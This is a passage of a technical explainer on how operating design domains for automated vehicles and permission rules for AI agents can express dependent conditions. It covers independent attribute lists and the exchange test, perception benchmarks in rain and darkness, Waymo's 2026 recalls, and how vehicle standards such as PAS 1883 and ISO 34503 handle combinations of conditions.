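# Attribute lists and conditional rules in defining where automated vehicles and AI agents may operate

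## What can a list of separate conditions say, and what can it not?

An operating domain is the set of conditions under which an automated system may act. The idea is most developed in automated driving, where a manufacturer might design a feature only for motorways in daylight and fair weather. Businesses that use AI agents similarly limit which tools an agent may use, on which data, and when dealing with whom. The simplest way to define an operating domain is with an independent list, which gives each condition its own set of permitted values and allows every combination of them. Such a list is short and easy to check, but it cannot make one condition depend on another, as many sensible restrictions do.

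### Operating domains for vehicles and for agents

SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the operational design domain (ODD) of a driving automation system as the conditions in which it was specifically designed to operate, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 of SAE's automation scale have such limits, while a Level 5 system, by definition, can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

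Each part of an ODD concerns an attribute, meaning one property of a situation, such as rainfall or road type. A situation is an assignment of one value to every attribute. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts the attributes into scenery (zones, lanes, junctions), environmental conditions (weather, illumination, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself), and also allows conditional statements. The standard defines the current operational domain (COD) as the current conditions in the vehicle's immediate vicinity. When the COD leaves the ODD, the system has to carry out a fallback manoeuvre, though it may tolerate a brief exit. In one of SAE's examples, a feature that requires visible lane lines keeps driving through a short stretch where they are hard to see, and prompts the human to take over only when the next such stretch lasts longer.

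An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools over several steps. Each request to run a tool with particular arguments is a tool call. A policy engine, which is software outside the model, applies permission rules to decide whether the call may run. For agents, the attributes include the tool, the class of data and the counterparty, meaning the person, organisation or system at the other end of the action. The pending tool call takes the place of the COD.

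The idea of an ODD extends fairly easily from cars to software. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, argue that all software, including software that learns, has an ODD by virtue of its design, whether or not anybody has written it down. However, a car may be unable to cope outside its ODD, while an agent can often do perfectly well what its permissions forbid, and the rule exists because its owner does not want it to.

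A permissive definition accepts every value of an attribute it doesn't mention, while a restrictive one excludes any situation in which the unmentioned feature occurs. ASAM, a standards association of car makers, suppliers and tool vendors, draws this distinction in its concept paper for the ODD language OpenODD.

### The product and the exchange test

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts all this in terms of sets. Let the attributes be A₁, …, Aₙ, and let Dᵢ be the set of values that attribute Aᵢ can take. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations of values,

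OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

and each element of it is one situation. An ODD is a subset of the OD. The COD is a single element, and monitoring means checking whether that element belongs to the subset. Shakeri's small example has two attributes, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and the presence of pedestrians (true or false), which gives 3 × 2 = 6 situations. An ODD of motorways without pedestrians contains one of the six.

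An independent list specifies a set of permitted values Pᵢ ⊆ Dᵢ for each attribute and accepts a situation when every one of its values is permitted. The list therefore accepts exactly the situations in P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ, so it can describe a wanted set of situations W only if W is such a product. Most sets are not. With three yes-or-no attributes, there are 256 possible sets of situations, and lists can describe 28 of them.

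Both vehicle sources suggest lists of separate conditions, but neither rules out conditions that combine variables. Under J3016, a feature works as designed only when all the variables that define its ODD satisfy the design criteria. This most naturally means one criterion per variable, though the wording leaves room for a criterion that involves two. Shakeri's worked specification (motorway, no pedestrians, speed below 60 km/h) is a plain list of three statements, but the underlying grammar also allows "not" in front of a whole conjunction, so "not both rain and night" is already a legal expression. Shakeri nevertheless leaves conditional statements to future work.

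A list can define W exactly when W contains every combination of the values that each attribute takes somewhere in W, which means that W equals the product of those sets of values. If the product is larger than W, then W has at least one forbidden combination, in which the values are each permitted but not all together. Gurov and Markov (2015) prove this equivalence for database tables in *Self-Correlation and Maximum Independence in Finite Relations*, where rows correspond to situations and columns to attributes.

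The exchange test gives the same result by comparing situations two at a time. If a list accepts two situations, s = (s₁, …, sₙ) and t = (t₁, …, tₙ), then sᵢ and tᵢ are both in Pᵢ for every i. The list must therefore also accept any situation whose i-th value is either sᵢ or tᵢ, because all its values are permitted. For example, a list that accepts a dry night and a rainy day also accepts a rainy night, even if its author did not intend that. If s and t differ in ten attributes, the list must accept all 1,024 combinations of their values.

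The converse also holds. Suppose W contains every mixture of any two of its members, and take any combination of values that each occur somewhere in W. We can build this combination by starting with a member of W that has the right first value, then swapping in the second value from a member that has it, then the third, and so on. Each swap produces a mixture of two members, so the result stays in W, and the last swap gives the chosen combination. A set is therefore a list exactly when it passes the exchange test.

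A list of separate conditions can allow an AI agent to combine them in harmful ways. Suppose a company wants an agent to send payroll records to the human resources department and price lists to outside suppliers. The list would give payroll records and price lists as the permitted data, and human resources and suppliers as the permitted recipients. It would therefore also let the agent send price lists to human resources, which is harmless, and payroll records to suppliers, which would disclose employees' pay outside the company.

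Merging two sound lists can cause the same problem. An example in ASAM's concept paper combines a highway ODD, with speeds up to 130 km/h in sunny weather, and an urban ODD, with speeds up to 50 km/h in sun or rain. The combined ODD ties each speed range to its road type and allows rain only on urban roads. Flattened into a single list, it would allow 130 km/h on a city street in the rain. Treating the two lists as separate ODDs doesn't solve this, because SAE International holds that a feature has only one ODD, however varied. Several lists side by side can describe any finite set of situations, but they then work as a conditional rule, because the permitted speed depends on the road.

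### Rain and night in a two-by-two table

Suppose a vehicle can operate in rain or in darkness, but not in both at once. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives four situations, and the definition should allow the three that don't combine rain and darkness.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | wanted | wanted |
| **Rain** | wanted | not wanted |

No list of separate conditions can permit only the three wanted situations. Together they include both kinds of weather and both kinds of light, so a list that permits all three must allow both kinds of each. It then also permits the fourth combination, which is not wanted.

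A cautious author chooses the largest list that accepts only wanted situations. "Day only, in any weather" and "dry only, at any hour" each accept two wanted situations and exclude a third. This error is lost use, because the definition excludes something the system could have done. A generous author chooses the smallest list that accepts every wanted situation, but that list accepts all four situations, including the rainy night, which is unintended permission. A carelessly chosen list can produce both errors. For example, "night only, in any weather" excludes the dry day and the rainy day but accepts the rainy night.

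The generous list is easier to find. Every wanted set has exactly one smallest list that contains it, and finding that list takes no judgement because it consists of every value that occurs in the wanted situations. *A proof-theoretic approach to abstract interpretation* (D'Silva, Palmigiano and colleagues, 2026) describes the same construction geometrically, as the smallest n-dimensional rectangle around a set of points. There may be more than one largest list inside a set. In the table two candidates tie, and somebody has to decide whether the operator would rather give up rain or night. An engineer who fills in a form attribute by attribute, ticking every value the system has to handle, will produce the generous list without noticing that there was a choice.

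Computer scientists encountered this problem long ago in abstract interpretation, a method of verifying programs by approximating everything they might do. *Abstract Program Slicing* (2016) uses the term "attribute-independent" for an approximation that treats each variable in isolation. Its example is a pair of numbers in which x is even exactly when y is odd. Separate descriptions would record only that each number may be even or odd, losing the relation between them. *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* says that descriptions without relations between variables are fast but imprecise, while those that include relations are much more precise but require a lot of computation. Its example is a short program that simulates random walks and records each end point in an array. To show that the program never writes outside the array, an analysis has to track how the position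 x relates to a second variable, so every analysis that treats the two separately fails.

Unlike in program verification, rounding outward to the smallest enclosing list is unsafe when writing permissions. In verification, if nothing in the enlarged set of behaviours crashes, nothing in the real set does either, so the worst outcome is a false alarm. In an operating domain, rounding outward lets the system act where nobody intended it to.

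An interaction between two attributes can make a list of separate conditions fail, but checking attributes in pairs cannot show that a list works. Suppose a vehicle can handle any two of rain, darkness and roadworks, but not all three. It can operate in seven of the eight possible situations, and every pair of values, including rain with darkness, occurs in at least one of them. A reviewer who checks two attributes at a time therefore finds no problem. The exchange test reveals the problem because it compares whole situations. Swapping values between a rainy night without roadworks and a rainy day with roadworks gives a rainy night with roadworks, which the vehicle cannot handle. Gurov and Markov point out that, for arbitrary tables, no analysis of pairs of attributes can settle whether a list is enough.

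Whether a list can describe a set of situations depends on how one divides up the attributes. If one replaces weather and light with a single attribute that has four values (dry day, rainy day, dry night, rainy night), the wanted set becomes an ordinary list of three permitted values. Combining all the attributes into one always works, but it means listing the situations one by one. Gurov and Markov prove that there is always a finest grouping in which the groups are independent. One can find it by identifying the smallest sets of attributes that have a missing combination, merging the sets that overlap, treating each merged group as a single attribute, and repeating these steps until nothing changes.

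The grouping has to be repeated because groups found in the first pass can still depend on each other. One of their examples has five situations described by four two-valued attributes, and the first pass sorts the attributes into two groups of two. Each group takes three combinations of values, so if the groups were independent, all nine pairings would occur. Only five do, so the two groups must be merged. When fewer attributes are linked, much of the list can stay as it is. For example, if rain and night depend on each other and on nothing else, a definition can handle those two together and keep a plain list for everything else.

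### Three kinds of dependence

The dependences a list cannot express take a few recurring forms. In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

**Only apart.** Two values are each permitted, but not both at once:

¬(rain ∧ night)

The vehicle may drive in rain and may drive at night, but may not drive in rain at night. One of the rules in ASAM's concept paper has the same form. It bans driving on motorways in the rain, and the paper writes it as an implication: if there is any rain, the road is not a motorway. This is equivalent to ruling out the combination of rain and a motorway. For the agent in the earlier example, the rule is ¬(payroll records ∧ outside supplier).

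**Only together.** One value requires another:

night → lit road

The formula means that the vehicle may drive at night only where there is street lighting. By day it may drive on both lit and unlit roads, so three of the four situations are again acceptable. The formula is equivalent to ¬(night ∧ unlit road), which is the "only apart" case with the second value reversed, and a list fails on it in the same way. In practice the two cases feel different, because people can see from an "only together" rule what would make the action acceptable. If an agent may write to outside recipients only with human approval, everyone involved knows how to get the message sent, whereas a vehicle that may not drive in rain at night can only wait. The requirement can also run in both directions, as with the even and odd numbers above. Then only two of the four combinations are acceptable and they share no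 value, so lists fit even less well. The largest list that stays within the acceptable situations contains one situation, and the smallest list that covers them contains all four.

**A limit that shifts.** The permitted range of a number depends on another attribute. ASAM's example is a top speed that falls in fog:

(speed ≤ 80 km/h) ∧ (heavy fog → speed ≤ 40 km/h)

Suppose a vehicle may drive at up to 80 km/h, but at no more than 40 km/h in heavy fog. A list of separate conditions could cap the speed at 40 km/h everywhere, which would rule out speeds above 40 km/h in clear air. It could exclude heavy fog, which would rule out driving slowly in fog. Or it could permit both heavy fog and speeds up to 80 km/h, which would let the vehicle drive at 80 km/h in heavy fog.

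A shifting limit with a single step can be rewritten as an "only apart" condition by splitting the speed range at 40 km/h: ¬(heavy fog ∧ speed > 40 km/h). One of the two draft notations in the concept paper does this by defining a high speed band, from 40 to 80 km/h, and declaring it unsuitable in heavy fog. But the next line, read literally, also rules out the low band in heavy fog, which leaves the vehicle no permitted speed there, contrary to the stated intention. The draft predates version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, which ASAM (2025) released in April of that year, and a mistake in a draft proves little about the finished language. Still, conditional rules are prone to this kind of mistake, while lists mostly are not.

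Dividing a range into bands is inexact when the limit on one attribute changes gradually with another. Weyns and Andersson describe a network of battery-powered sensors that can deliver 30 packets of data per second while interference lies between 0 and −10 dB. From there its capacity declines gradually, to 10 packets per second at −30 dB. A finite number of bands can only approximate this decline in steps, so it either excludes some throughput the network can deliver or includes some it cannot. Adding bands reduces the error but never eliminates it. An exact definition needs a formula that contains both attributes, throughput ≤ f(interference), where f gives the network's capacity at each level of interference.

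## What is the evidence that conditions interact?

The limits of a list that treats each condition independently matter only if real systems have forbidden combinations. The faults in Waymo's robotaxis in 2026 are fairly good evidence that some do, because they appeared when two conditions occurred together, such as a flooded lane and a fast road. Measurements of how well vehicles see in rain and darkness together are weaker evidence, because the available test sets either leave out one of the combinations or have results averaged across them.

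### How to measure an interaction

Two conditions interact when the loss of performance under both differs from what we would expect from the two separate losses. Measuring this takes four tests: one with neither condition, one with each condition alone, and one with both. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians on dry days, 60% on rainy days and 60% on dry nights. Rain and darkness each lower detection by 30 percentage points. If the losses add, the detector should find 90 − 30 − 30 = 30% on rainy nights. If they multiply, each condition leaves two thirds of the detections, so the detector should find 90 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 40%.

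Suppose the detector actually finds 35% of pedestrians on rainy nights. This is better than the result of adding the two effects, which would suggest that rain and darkness soften each other's effects, but worse than the result of multiplying them, which would suggest that they aggravate each other's effects. Adding is right if rain and darkness hide different pedestrians, while multiplying is right if they act independently, because darkness would then have hidden some of the pedestrians lost to rain. The result also depends on whether one counts hits or misses. Multiplying the effects on the miss rates (10%, 40% and 40%) would predict that the detector misses 160% of pedestrians on rainy nights, which is impossible.

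Whether the losses add or multiply often makes no difference to an operating domain. If the manufacturer requires a detection rate of at least 50%, rainy days and dry nights both pass, while rainy nights fail whether the rate is 30, 35 or 40%. A combination can therefore be forbidden without any statistical interaction, if the two losses together exceed the safety margin. If the requirement were only 30%, rainy nights would be allowed even if rain and darkness did interact. Whoever defines the domain mainly needs a measurement under the combined condition, whatever the separate losses predict.

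### Perception in rain and darkness

*MUSES* (Brödermann et al., 2024) presents a dataset of 2,500 annotated driving scenes that covers every kind of weather both by day and by night. Many object detection papers, including *FOUND* (2025), instead use the DWD benchmark, in which a detector is trained only on clear days and then tested in four conditions absent from its training data. The table gives the number of MUSES scenes for each combination of weather and time of day and marks the combinations that DWD includes.

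| | MUSES, day | MUSES, night | DWD, day | DWD, dusk | DWD, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | 500 | 250 | yes | no | yes |
| **Rain** | 334 | 250 | no | yes | yes |
| **Fog** | 333 | 250 | yes | no | no |
| **Snow** | 333 | 250 | no | no | no |

MUSES has scenes for every combination of weather and light, but its main results give separate scores for each. Brödermann et al. tested a model that labels every pixel of a scene and separates individual objects. They scored it by panoptic quality, on which 100 is perfect, first with a camera alone and then after adding an event camera (which registers changes in brightness), radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses).

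| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera only** | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 39.4 |
| **All four sensors** | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 49.7 |

Averages like these cannot show whether rain and darkness interact. Suppose one system scores 60 on clear days, 40 on clear nights, 40 on rainy days and 20 on rainy nights. Another scores 50 in the first three conditions and 10 on rainy nights. With equal numbers of scenes in each condition, both systems average 50 in clear weather, 30 in rain, 50 by day and 30 at night. But rain and darkness each lower the first system's score by 20 points, with or without the other, while they lower the second system's score only when they occur together.

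The averages also mix the effects of rain and darkness. Night scenes make up 43% of the rain scenes in MUSES but only 33% of the clear ones. Since the camera-only model scores 10 points lower at night, roughly one of the 3.4 points it appears to lose in rain may be due to darkness.

Scoring each combination separately would help, but the samples are small. The test set has 750 scenes, divided in proportion to the conditions, which leaves about 75 for each kind of weather at night. An estimate of an interaction combines the sampling errors of four scores. If each scene were a single pass-or-fail trial with a pass rate near one half, the estimate for rain and night would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because a scene contains many objects, though objects in the same scene aren't independent because they share rain and light.

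A different problem with DWD is that it has no rainy days, so nobody can use it to calculate how much rain lowers a detector's score in daylight. *GIFT* (2026) reports a detector that scores 65.9% at dusk in rain, 49.9% at night in rain and 58.3% in daytime fog. These scores are mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. In rain, the score falls 16 points from dusk to night. That drop may be larger than it would be in dry weather, but the benchmark has no dry dusk to compare it with. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) separates the conditions further by treating night as a fourth category beside clear, fog and rain. It finds that detection is least stable at night, but its design has no category for rainy nights.

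How much performance drops under a combination of conditions also depends on the detector. In *RT-SDGOD* (2026), a new detector beats its baseline by 5.5 points on rainy nights and 1.6 points on clear nights, which narrows the gap between the two conditions by 3.9 points. The method in *FOUND* improves both by about two points, so the gap stays about the same. A rule that forbids a combination may therefore become unnecessary when the software is updated.

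Scenes in different weather also contain different things, which can hide an interaction or create a false one. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) found that a detector scored higher on ACDC, another driving dataset, in some kinds of bad weather than in clear weather. The clear images contained smaller and more difficult objects, which probably explains much of the result. In MUSES, too, the annotated objects are closer on average in adverse conditions.

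### From seeing to stopping

Even a complete set of perception scores would miss some forbidden combinations, because rain and darkness can affect different parts of the driving task. Consider a car travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) that takes t = 0.5 seconds to react. With a deceleration of a, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. It then needs 35 metres to stop in the dry and 50 metres in the wet. Suppose also that it detects a pedestrian at 80 metres by day and 45 metres at night, and that rain doesn't affect detection at all. Subtracting the stopping distance from the detection distance gives the margin:

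| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | 45 m | 10 m |
| **Wet** | 30 m | −5 m |

The car can stop in time in three of the four situations but not on a wet road at night. The wet road reduces the stopping margin by 15 metres and darkness reduces it by 35. Together they reduce it by exactly 50, so by that measure the conditions do not interact, even though the combination is unsafe. An emergency-braking test on a track in all four conditions would measure this margin directly, which a detection benchmark cannot do because it does not test braking or how the road surface affects it.

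Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, make a similar division for a self-parking car. Their analysis of possible causes links object detection to weather, lighting, sun angle and speed, and braking to road surface and speed. They also learn operating limits from simulated drives with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data on one attribute at a time. Several of these limits are conditional. For example, when the sun angle exceeds 0.19, one rule accepts speeds up to 43.79 km/h within certain limits on fog and vehicle lighting, and a companion rule rejects higher speeds.

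These rules are poor evidence of a real interaction. A decision tree tends to produce conditional rules whatever the data, because every split after the first applies only within one branch. Some of the published rules also conflict. The rule that rejects speeds above 43.79 km/h overlaps with another that accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h in lighter rain. If the fog value is visibility in metres, as the paper defines it, the rules accept thick fog and reject thinner fog in heavier rain at speeds above 56.64 km/h. The tree has probably picked up chance patterns in the simulated drives.

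### Published operating conditions

A long set of operating conditions can be a plain list even if it looks like a rule about combinations. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that let the driver look away from the road, worked only at up to 64 km/h, in congested motorway traffic, in fair weather, by day and on roads with high-definition maps, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). All these conditions must hold at once, but none depends on another, so an independent list describes them exactly. The list excludes both dry nights and rainy days, so it provides no evidence about whether rain and night interact. Mercedes also tied Drive Pilot's speed limits to the lane and to a vehicle ahead, which does require a conditional rule.

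Drive Pilot also shows how a cautious list can limit a system's usefulness. German regulators approved it in late 2021, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023. But few customers used it, and Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and later out of the revised EQS. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that its usefulness was limited. The Ukrainian site Auto24 reports in *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* that Mercedes is pausing Level 3 because the technology proved too restricted for real conditions. Mercedes is now working on driver assistance that requires the driver's constant attention, and expects cars with Level 4 automation after 2030.

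Map services can express permissions in which one condition depends on another. NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes a map format in which a server marks each road or lane as allowed or prohibited for a particular driving system. A car must not activate the system on a prohibited road or lane, and it still checks conditions with its own sensors on an allowed one. The marking can depend on the time of day or the day of the week, so a motorway feature might be allowed only outside peak hours, or a reversible lane might be open to automation only during certain periods. The format covers more than 26 standard types of system, from Level 0 to Level 4, and manufacturers can add their own.

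This shows that the industry has a use for conditional permissions, but not that driving systems perform worse under particular combinations of conditions. The format doesn't specify how the server reaches its decisions. A ban at peak hours might be a response to heavy traffic, in which case time of day is only a proxy for traffic density.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a Texas road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, as ABC7 News reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company described the defect as a combination of flooding and higher-speed roads, where the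 vehicle may slow but not stop for a flooded lane.

Waymo's interim remedy also combined conditions. On the day of the incident, the company began using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads, rather than all fast roads or all rain. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. According to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service during heavy rain and flooding on November 18. This measure was blunter because it took cars off slow streets as well as fast ones.

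In April, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones on freeways. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes, which could occur together. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second cause requires three conditions at once: a freeway, a construction zone and another hazard.

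Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them, and began returning to freeways on June 25. But on November 5, three vehicles entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on November 11. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones with workers present, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Its cars continue to use surface streets.

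Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, all without collisions or injuries. As of November 30, Waymo had no final fix and had removed freeways from the operating domain as an interim remedy.

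This remedy removes a whole attribute value, freeways. The faults involved freeways with closures, but the cars lost access to every freeway, including those with no roadworks. The DMV and Waymo chose a cautious list, like the one in the rain-and-night example, and accepted the lost use.

They had good reason to do so, because a conditional rule against freeways with construction depends on detecting the construction, and failing to recognise it was one of the causes of the earlier incidents. A car's map always shows whether the car is on a freeway. Waymo had also tried to improve its handling of planned closures after the spring incidents, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Flood risk is easier to handle with a conditional rule because forecasts and maps can identify many dangerous times and places in advance.

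It is less certain that the combination caused the construction faults. The software may be just as likely to misread a closure on a city street, with high speeds and exposed workers only making the mistake more dangerous on a freeway. Risk is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it does, so a combination can be unacceptable even if errors are equally likely everywhere. Settling the question would require knowing how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly on freeways and on streets, but the summer recall report counts only the failures on freeways.

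### Poor visibility as a single cause

Some apparent interactions may come from one cause that nobody measured. Suppose a car needs to see 80 metres to drive safely. It can see 200 metres on a clear day, and rain and darkness each halve that distance. The car can then drive in rain or in darkness, when it sees 100 metres, but not on a rainy night, when it sees 50. Only visibility matters here, so a list that requires at least 80 metres of it would describe the limit exactly, even though the results look like a forbidden combination of rain and darkness.

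On this reading, a rule against rain at night is a rough substitute for a visibility limit. It would stop the car in light drizzle on a well-lit street, where the car might see 90 metres, but not in dense daytime fog. One can test this explanation by comparing situations with the same visibility but different combinations of rain and light. If performance is the same, visibility explains the apparent interaction. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance take a similar view in naming poor visibility as an example of a condition that triggers a hazard.

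Visibility probably explains part of the effect, but the evidence suggests it cannot explain all of it. In MUSES, adding three sensors to the camera cut the performance gap between day and night from 10.0 points to 4.4, but widened the gap between clear weather and fog from 2.3 points to 5.0. The camera-only and four-sensor models were tested on the same scenes, so differences in traffic don't account for the change. If performance depended on a single visibility value, we would expect both gaps to shrink. The result suggests that fog and darkness impair the sensors in different ways, although it is only one comparison and the separate averages still mix weather with light.

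A more basic problem is that no fixed visibility limit can exclude every unsafe situation in the braking example without also excluding some safe ones, because seeing 45 metres ahead is enough on a dry road but not on a wet one. An attribute that measured the stopping margin could separate safe situations from unsafe ones, but it would have to combine visibility, speed and grip. Poor visibility also does not explain why the car in Texas drove onto a flooded road, since it had already detected the water.

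## How do vehicle standards express combinations of conditions?

Vehicle standards use a taxonomy and a definition format to define an ODD. The taxonomy names the attributes and arranges them in a tree, so that two companies mean the same thing by "heavy rain". Developers use the definition format to state, in sentences or code, which values are inside the ODD and which are outside. A taxonomy alone cannot make one condition depend on another, so conditional rules have to come from the format. The main documents from 2018 to 2020 concentrate on taxonomies and deal with dependence between conditions mostly in notes and examples. ISO 34503 included such dependence in a format for human readers in 2023, and ASAM's OpenODD added a format for machines in 2025. Both leave the choice of rules to the developer.

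### Attributes in a tree

*A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written for NHTSA, contains an early taxonomy of ODD attributes. It draws on a review of more than 50 sources and has six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. The framework builds each test scenario from four dimensions (manoeuvres, ODD elements, responses to objects and events, and behaviour after a failure) and describes each dimension as a checklist of sorts. A tester creates a combination of conditions by picking an item from every checklist, but the checklists don't record which combinations the vehicle can handle.

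Britain's equivalent is PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a British Standards Institution (BSI) specification (Khastgir, 2020, technical author). It uses the same three main branches that ISO 34503 later adopted. The environmental branch includes rainfall, with suggested classes from light rain (under 2.5 mm per hour) to cloudburst (over 100 mm per hour). It also includes illumination, with day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux and low ambient light in between. The taxonomy classifies these conditions separately and has no way to express a combination such as a cloudburst at night.

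Drawing another line in the tree wouldn't help, because every line in ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD means "is a type of", as a sports car is a type of car. A line from rain to night would mean that night is a type of rain. Dividing motorways into dry and wet motorways would fit the tree, since both are types of motorway, but it would create combined attributes, as in the rain-and-night example, and every other road type would need the same division.

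The attribute tree determines how much each conditional rule covers. Under PAS 1883, anyone who names an attribute at a high level has to comply with everything below it. The specification distinguishes two kinds of motorway, with and without active traffic management, and suggests five classes of rain, so a single rule against motorways in rainfall excludes ten combinations. If a vehicle can handle light rain on a motorway but nothing heavier, that rule excludes too much and has to name the heavier classes instead.

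The same rule may also permit different things under different taxonomies, because they classify borderline conditions differently. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) is an industry group whose members in 2020 included Ford, General Motors and Toyota. Its lexicon of ODD terms defines drizzle separately from rain, as droplets smaller than half a millimetre (AVSC, 2020). The sample tree in ASAM's concept paper puts drizzle under particulates, with fog and haze, but rainfall under weather. Under that tree, a ban on driving on motorways in rain would not cover drizzle, although drizzle also wets the road. Under PAS 1883, which classifies rain by its rate, drizzle would probably count as light rain, so the ban would apply.

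### Checklists and written exceptions

The format of an ODD definition is outside the scope of PAS 1883, but an annex illustrates two possibilities. One is a checklist with a row for each attribute: motorways yes, A-roads yes, B-roads yes, minor roads no, at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide. The other gives largely the same information in sentences that begin "we allow" or "we do not allow", then ends with a single line under the heading "Exceptions" that bars motorways in rainfall. Khastgir points out that the checklist is easy to complete but might not capture dependences like this one between road type and weather.

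The trouble comes from having only one row per attribute, and a different kind of table would work. The exception needs two rows if each row describes a permitted group of situations:

| Road types | Rainfall |
|---|---|
| Motorways, A-roads, B-roads | None |
| A-roads, B-roads | Any |

A situation is inside the ODD if it fits at least one row. Each row is an independent list, and together the rows express the exception exactly. The text version makes the exception obvious, while a reader of the table has to notice that motorways are missing from the second row.

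The other remarks about dependence in the 2020 specification are non-binding commentary. One note gives the example of a vehicle with a maximum speed of 70 mph without rain and 40 mph in rain. Another advises developers to consider the combined effect of weather conditions, such as a high rainfall rate and a strong breeze.

The speed limit and the motorway ban have different consequences if rain begins during a journey. The vehicle can comply with the lower speed limit by slowing down. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it would go from 70 to 40 mph in about seven seconds and 165 metres. It cannot leave a motorway until the next exit, so under the motorway ban it has to anticipate the rain, hand over to a human or make a fallback manoeuvre. The more the permitted values depend on something the vehicle cannot change, the earlier it needs warning of a boundary. ISO therefore calls for monitoring that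 forecasts the boundary early enough to respond.

PAS 1883 also reproduces the ODD of a real trial, the Capri project's off-road test at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The text version allows wind up to 15 m/s, rainfall up to 10 mm per hour, light and moderate snow, and both day and night, with no exceptions. It therefore allows driving at night when wind and rain are both at their limits. On the specification's scales, that is a near gale with heavy rain, which is worse than the strong breeze in its warning about combined weather. This may have been safe for vehicles in a park, but the list doesn't show whether the project tested such a night or only tested wind and rain separately.

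AVSC's guidance for fleets of Level 4 vehicles recommends starting with a map of particular streets instead of general road types. The developer then adds the constraints that apply there. In a sample table for downtown Detroit, the weather and road-surface entries form a plain list, even though the table allows light rain and light snow "provided road surface conditions are not exceeded". Another row already excludes standing water and snow-covered roads in all weathers, so the proviso adds nothing to it.

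A second sample describes much the same ODD in prose but has no separate condition on the road surface. It allows fair weather, light rain and light snow, provided that snow does not cover the road. If the proviso applies only when snow is falling, the vehicle may use a snow-covered street in fair weather after a storm, which the table forbids. AVSC presumably meant the proviso to apply in all weather. Prose can express dependences between conditions that a checklist cannot, but it can also leave those dependences ambiguous.

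The lexicon names some combinations of conditions, so a developer can permit or exclude them in an ordinary list. A school zone can have limits in both space and time. A low-lying area prone to flooding or standing water in rain counts as a dynamic zone, which combines place and weather. This approach suits companies that run fleets from detailed maps, and Waymo's interim controls on flood-prone fast roads in 2026 worked in a similar way. AVSC also mentions that a developer might avoid certain roads during rush hour, which is a conditional rule linking road and time.

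However, a simple label can also hide a combination of conditions from the public. AVSC explains that "moderate rain" in a published ODD can stand for how much the rain obscures the sensors and how this affects performance together with other variables, even if the vehicle doesn't measure "moderate rain" itself. The developer's actual limit may therefore depend on several conditions when a passenger sees only one.

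### From a note to a requirement

ISO 34503 turned a non-binding note in PAS 1883 into a requirement. In both documents, ODD attributes may depend on each other. PAS 1883 says that their relationship "may" follow a prescribed format, while ISO 34503 says that it "shall" be defined in a prescribed format, which Clause 12 sets out. The ISO example keeps the 70 and 40 used in PAS 1883 but changes the unit from miles per hour to kilometres per hour.

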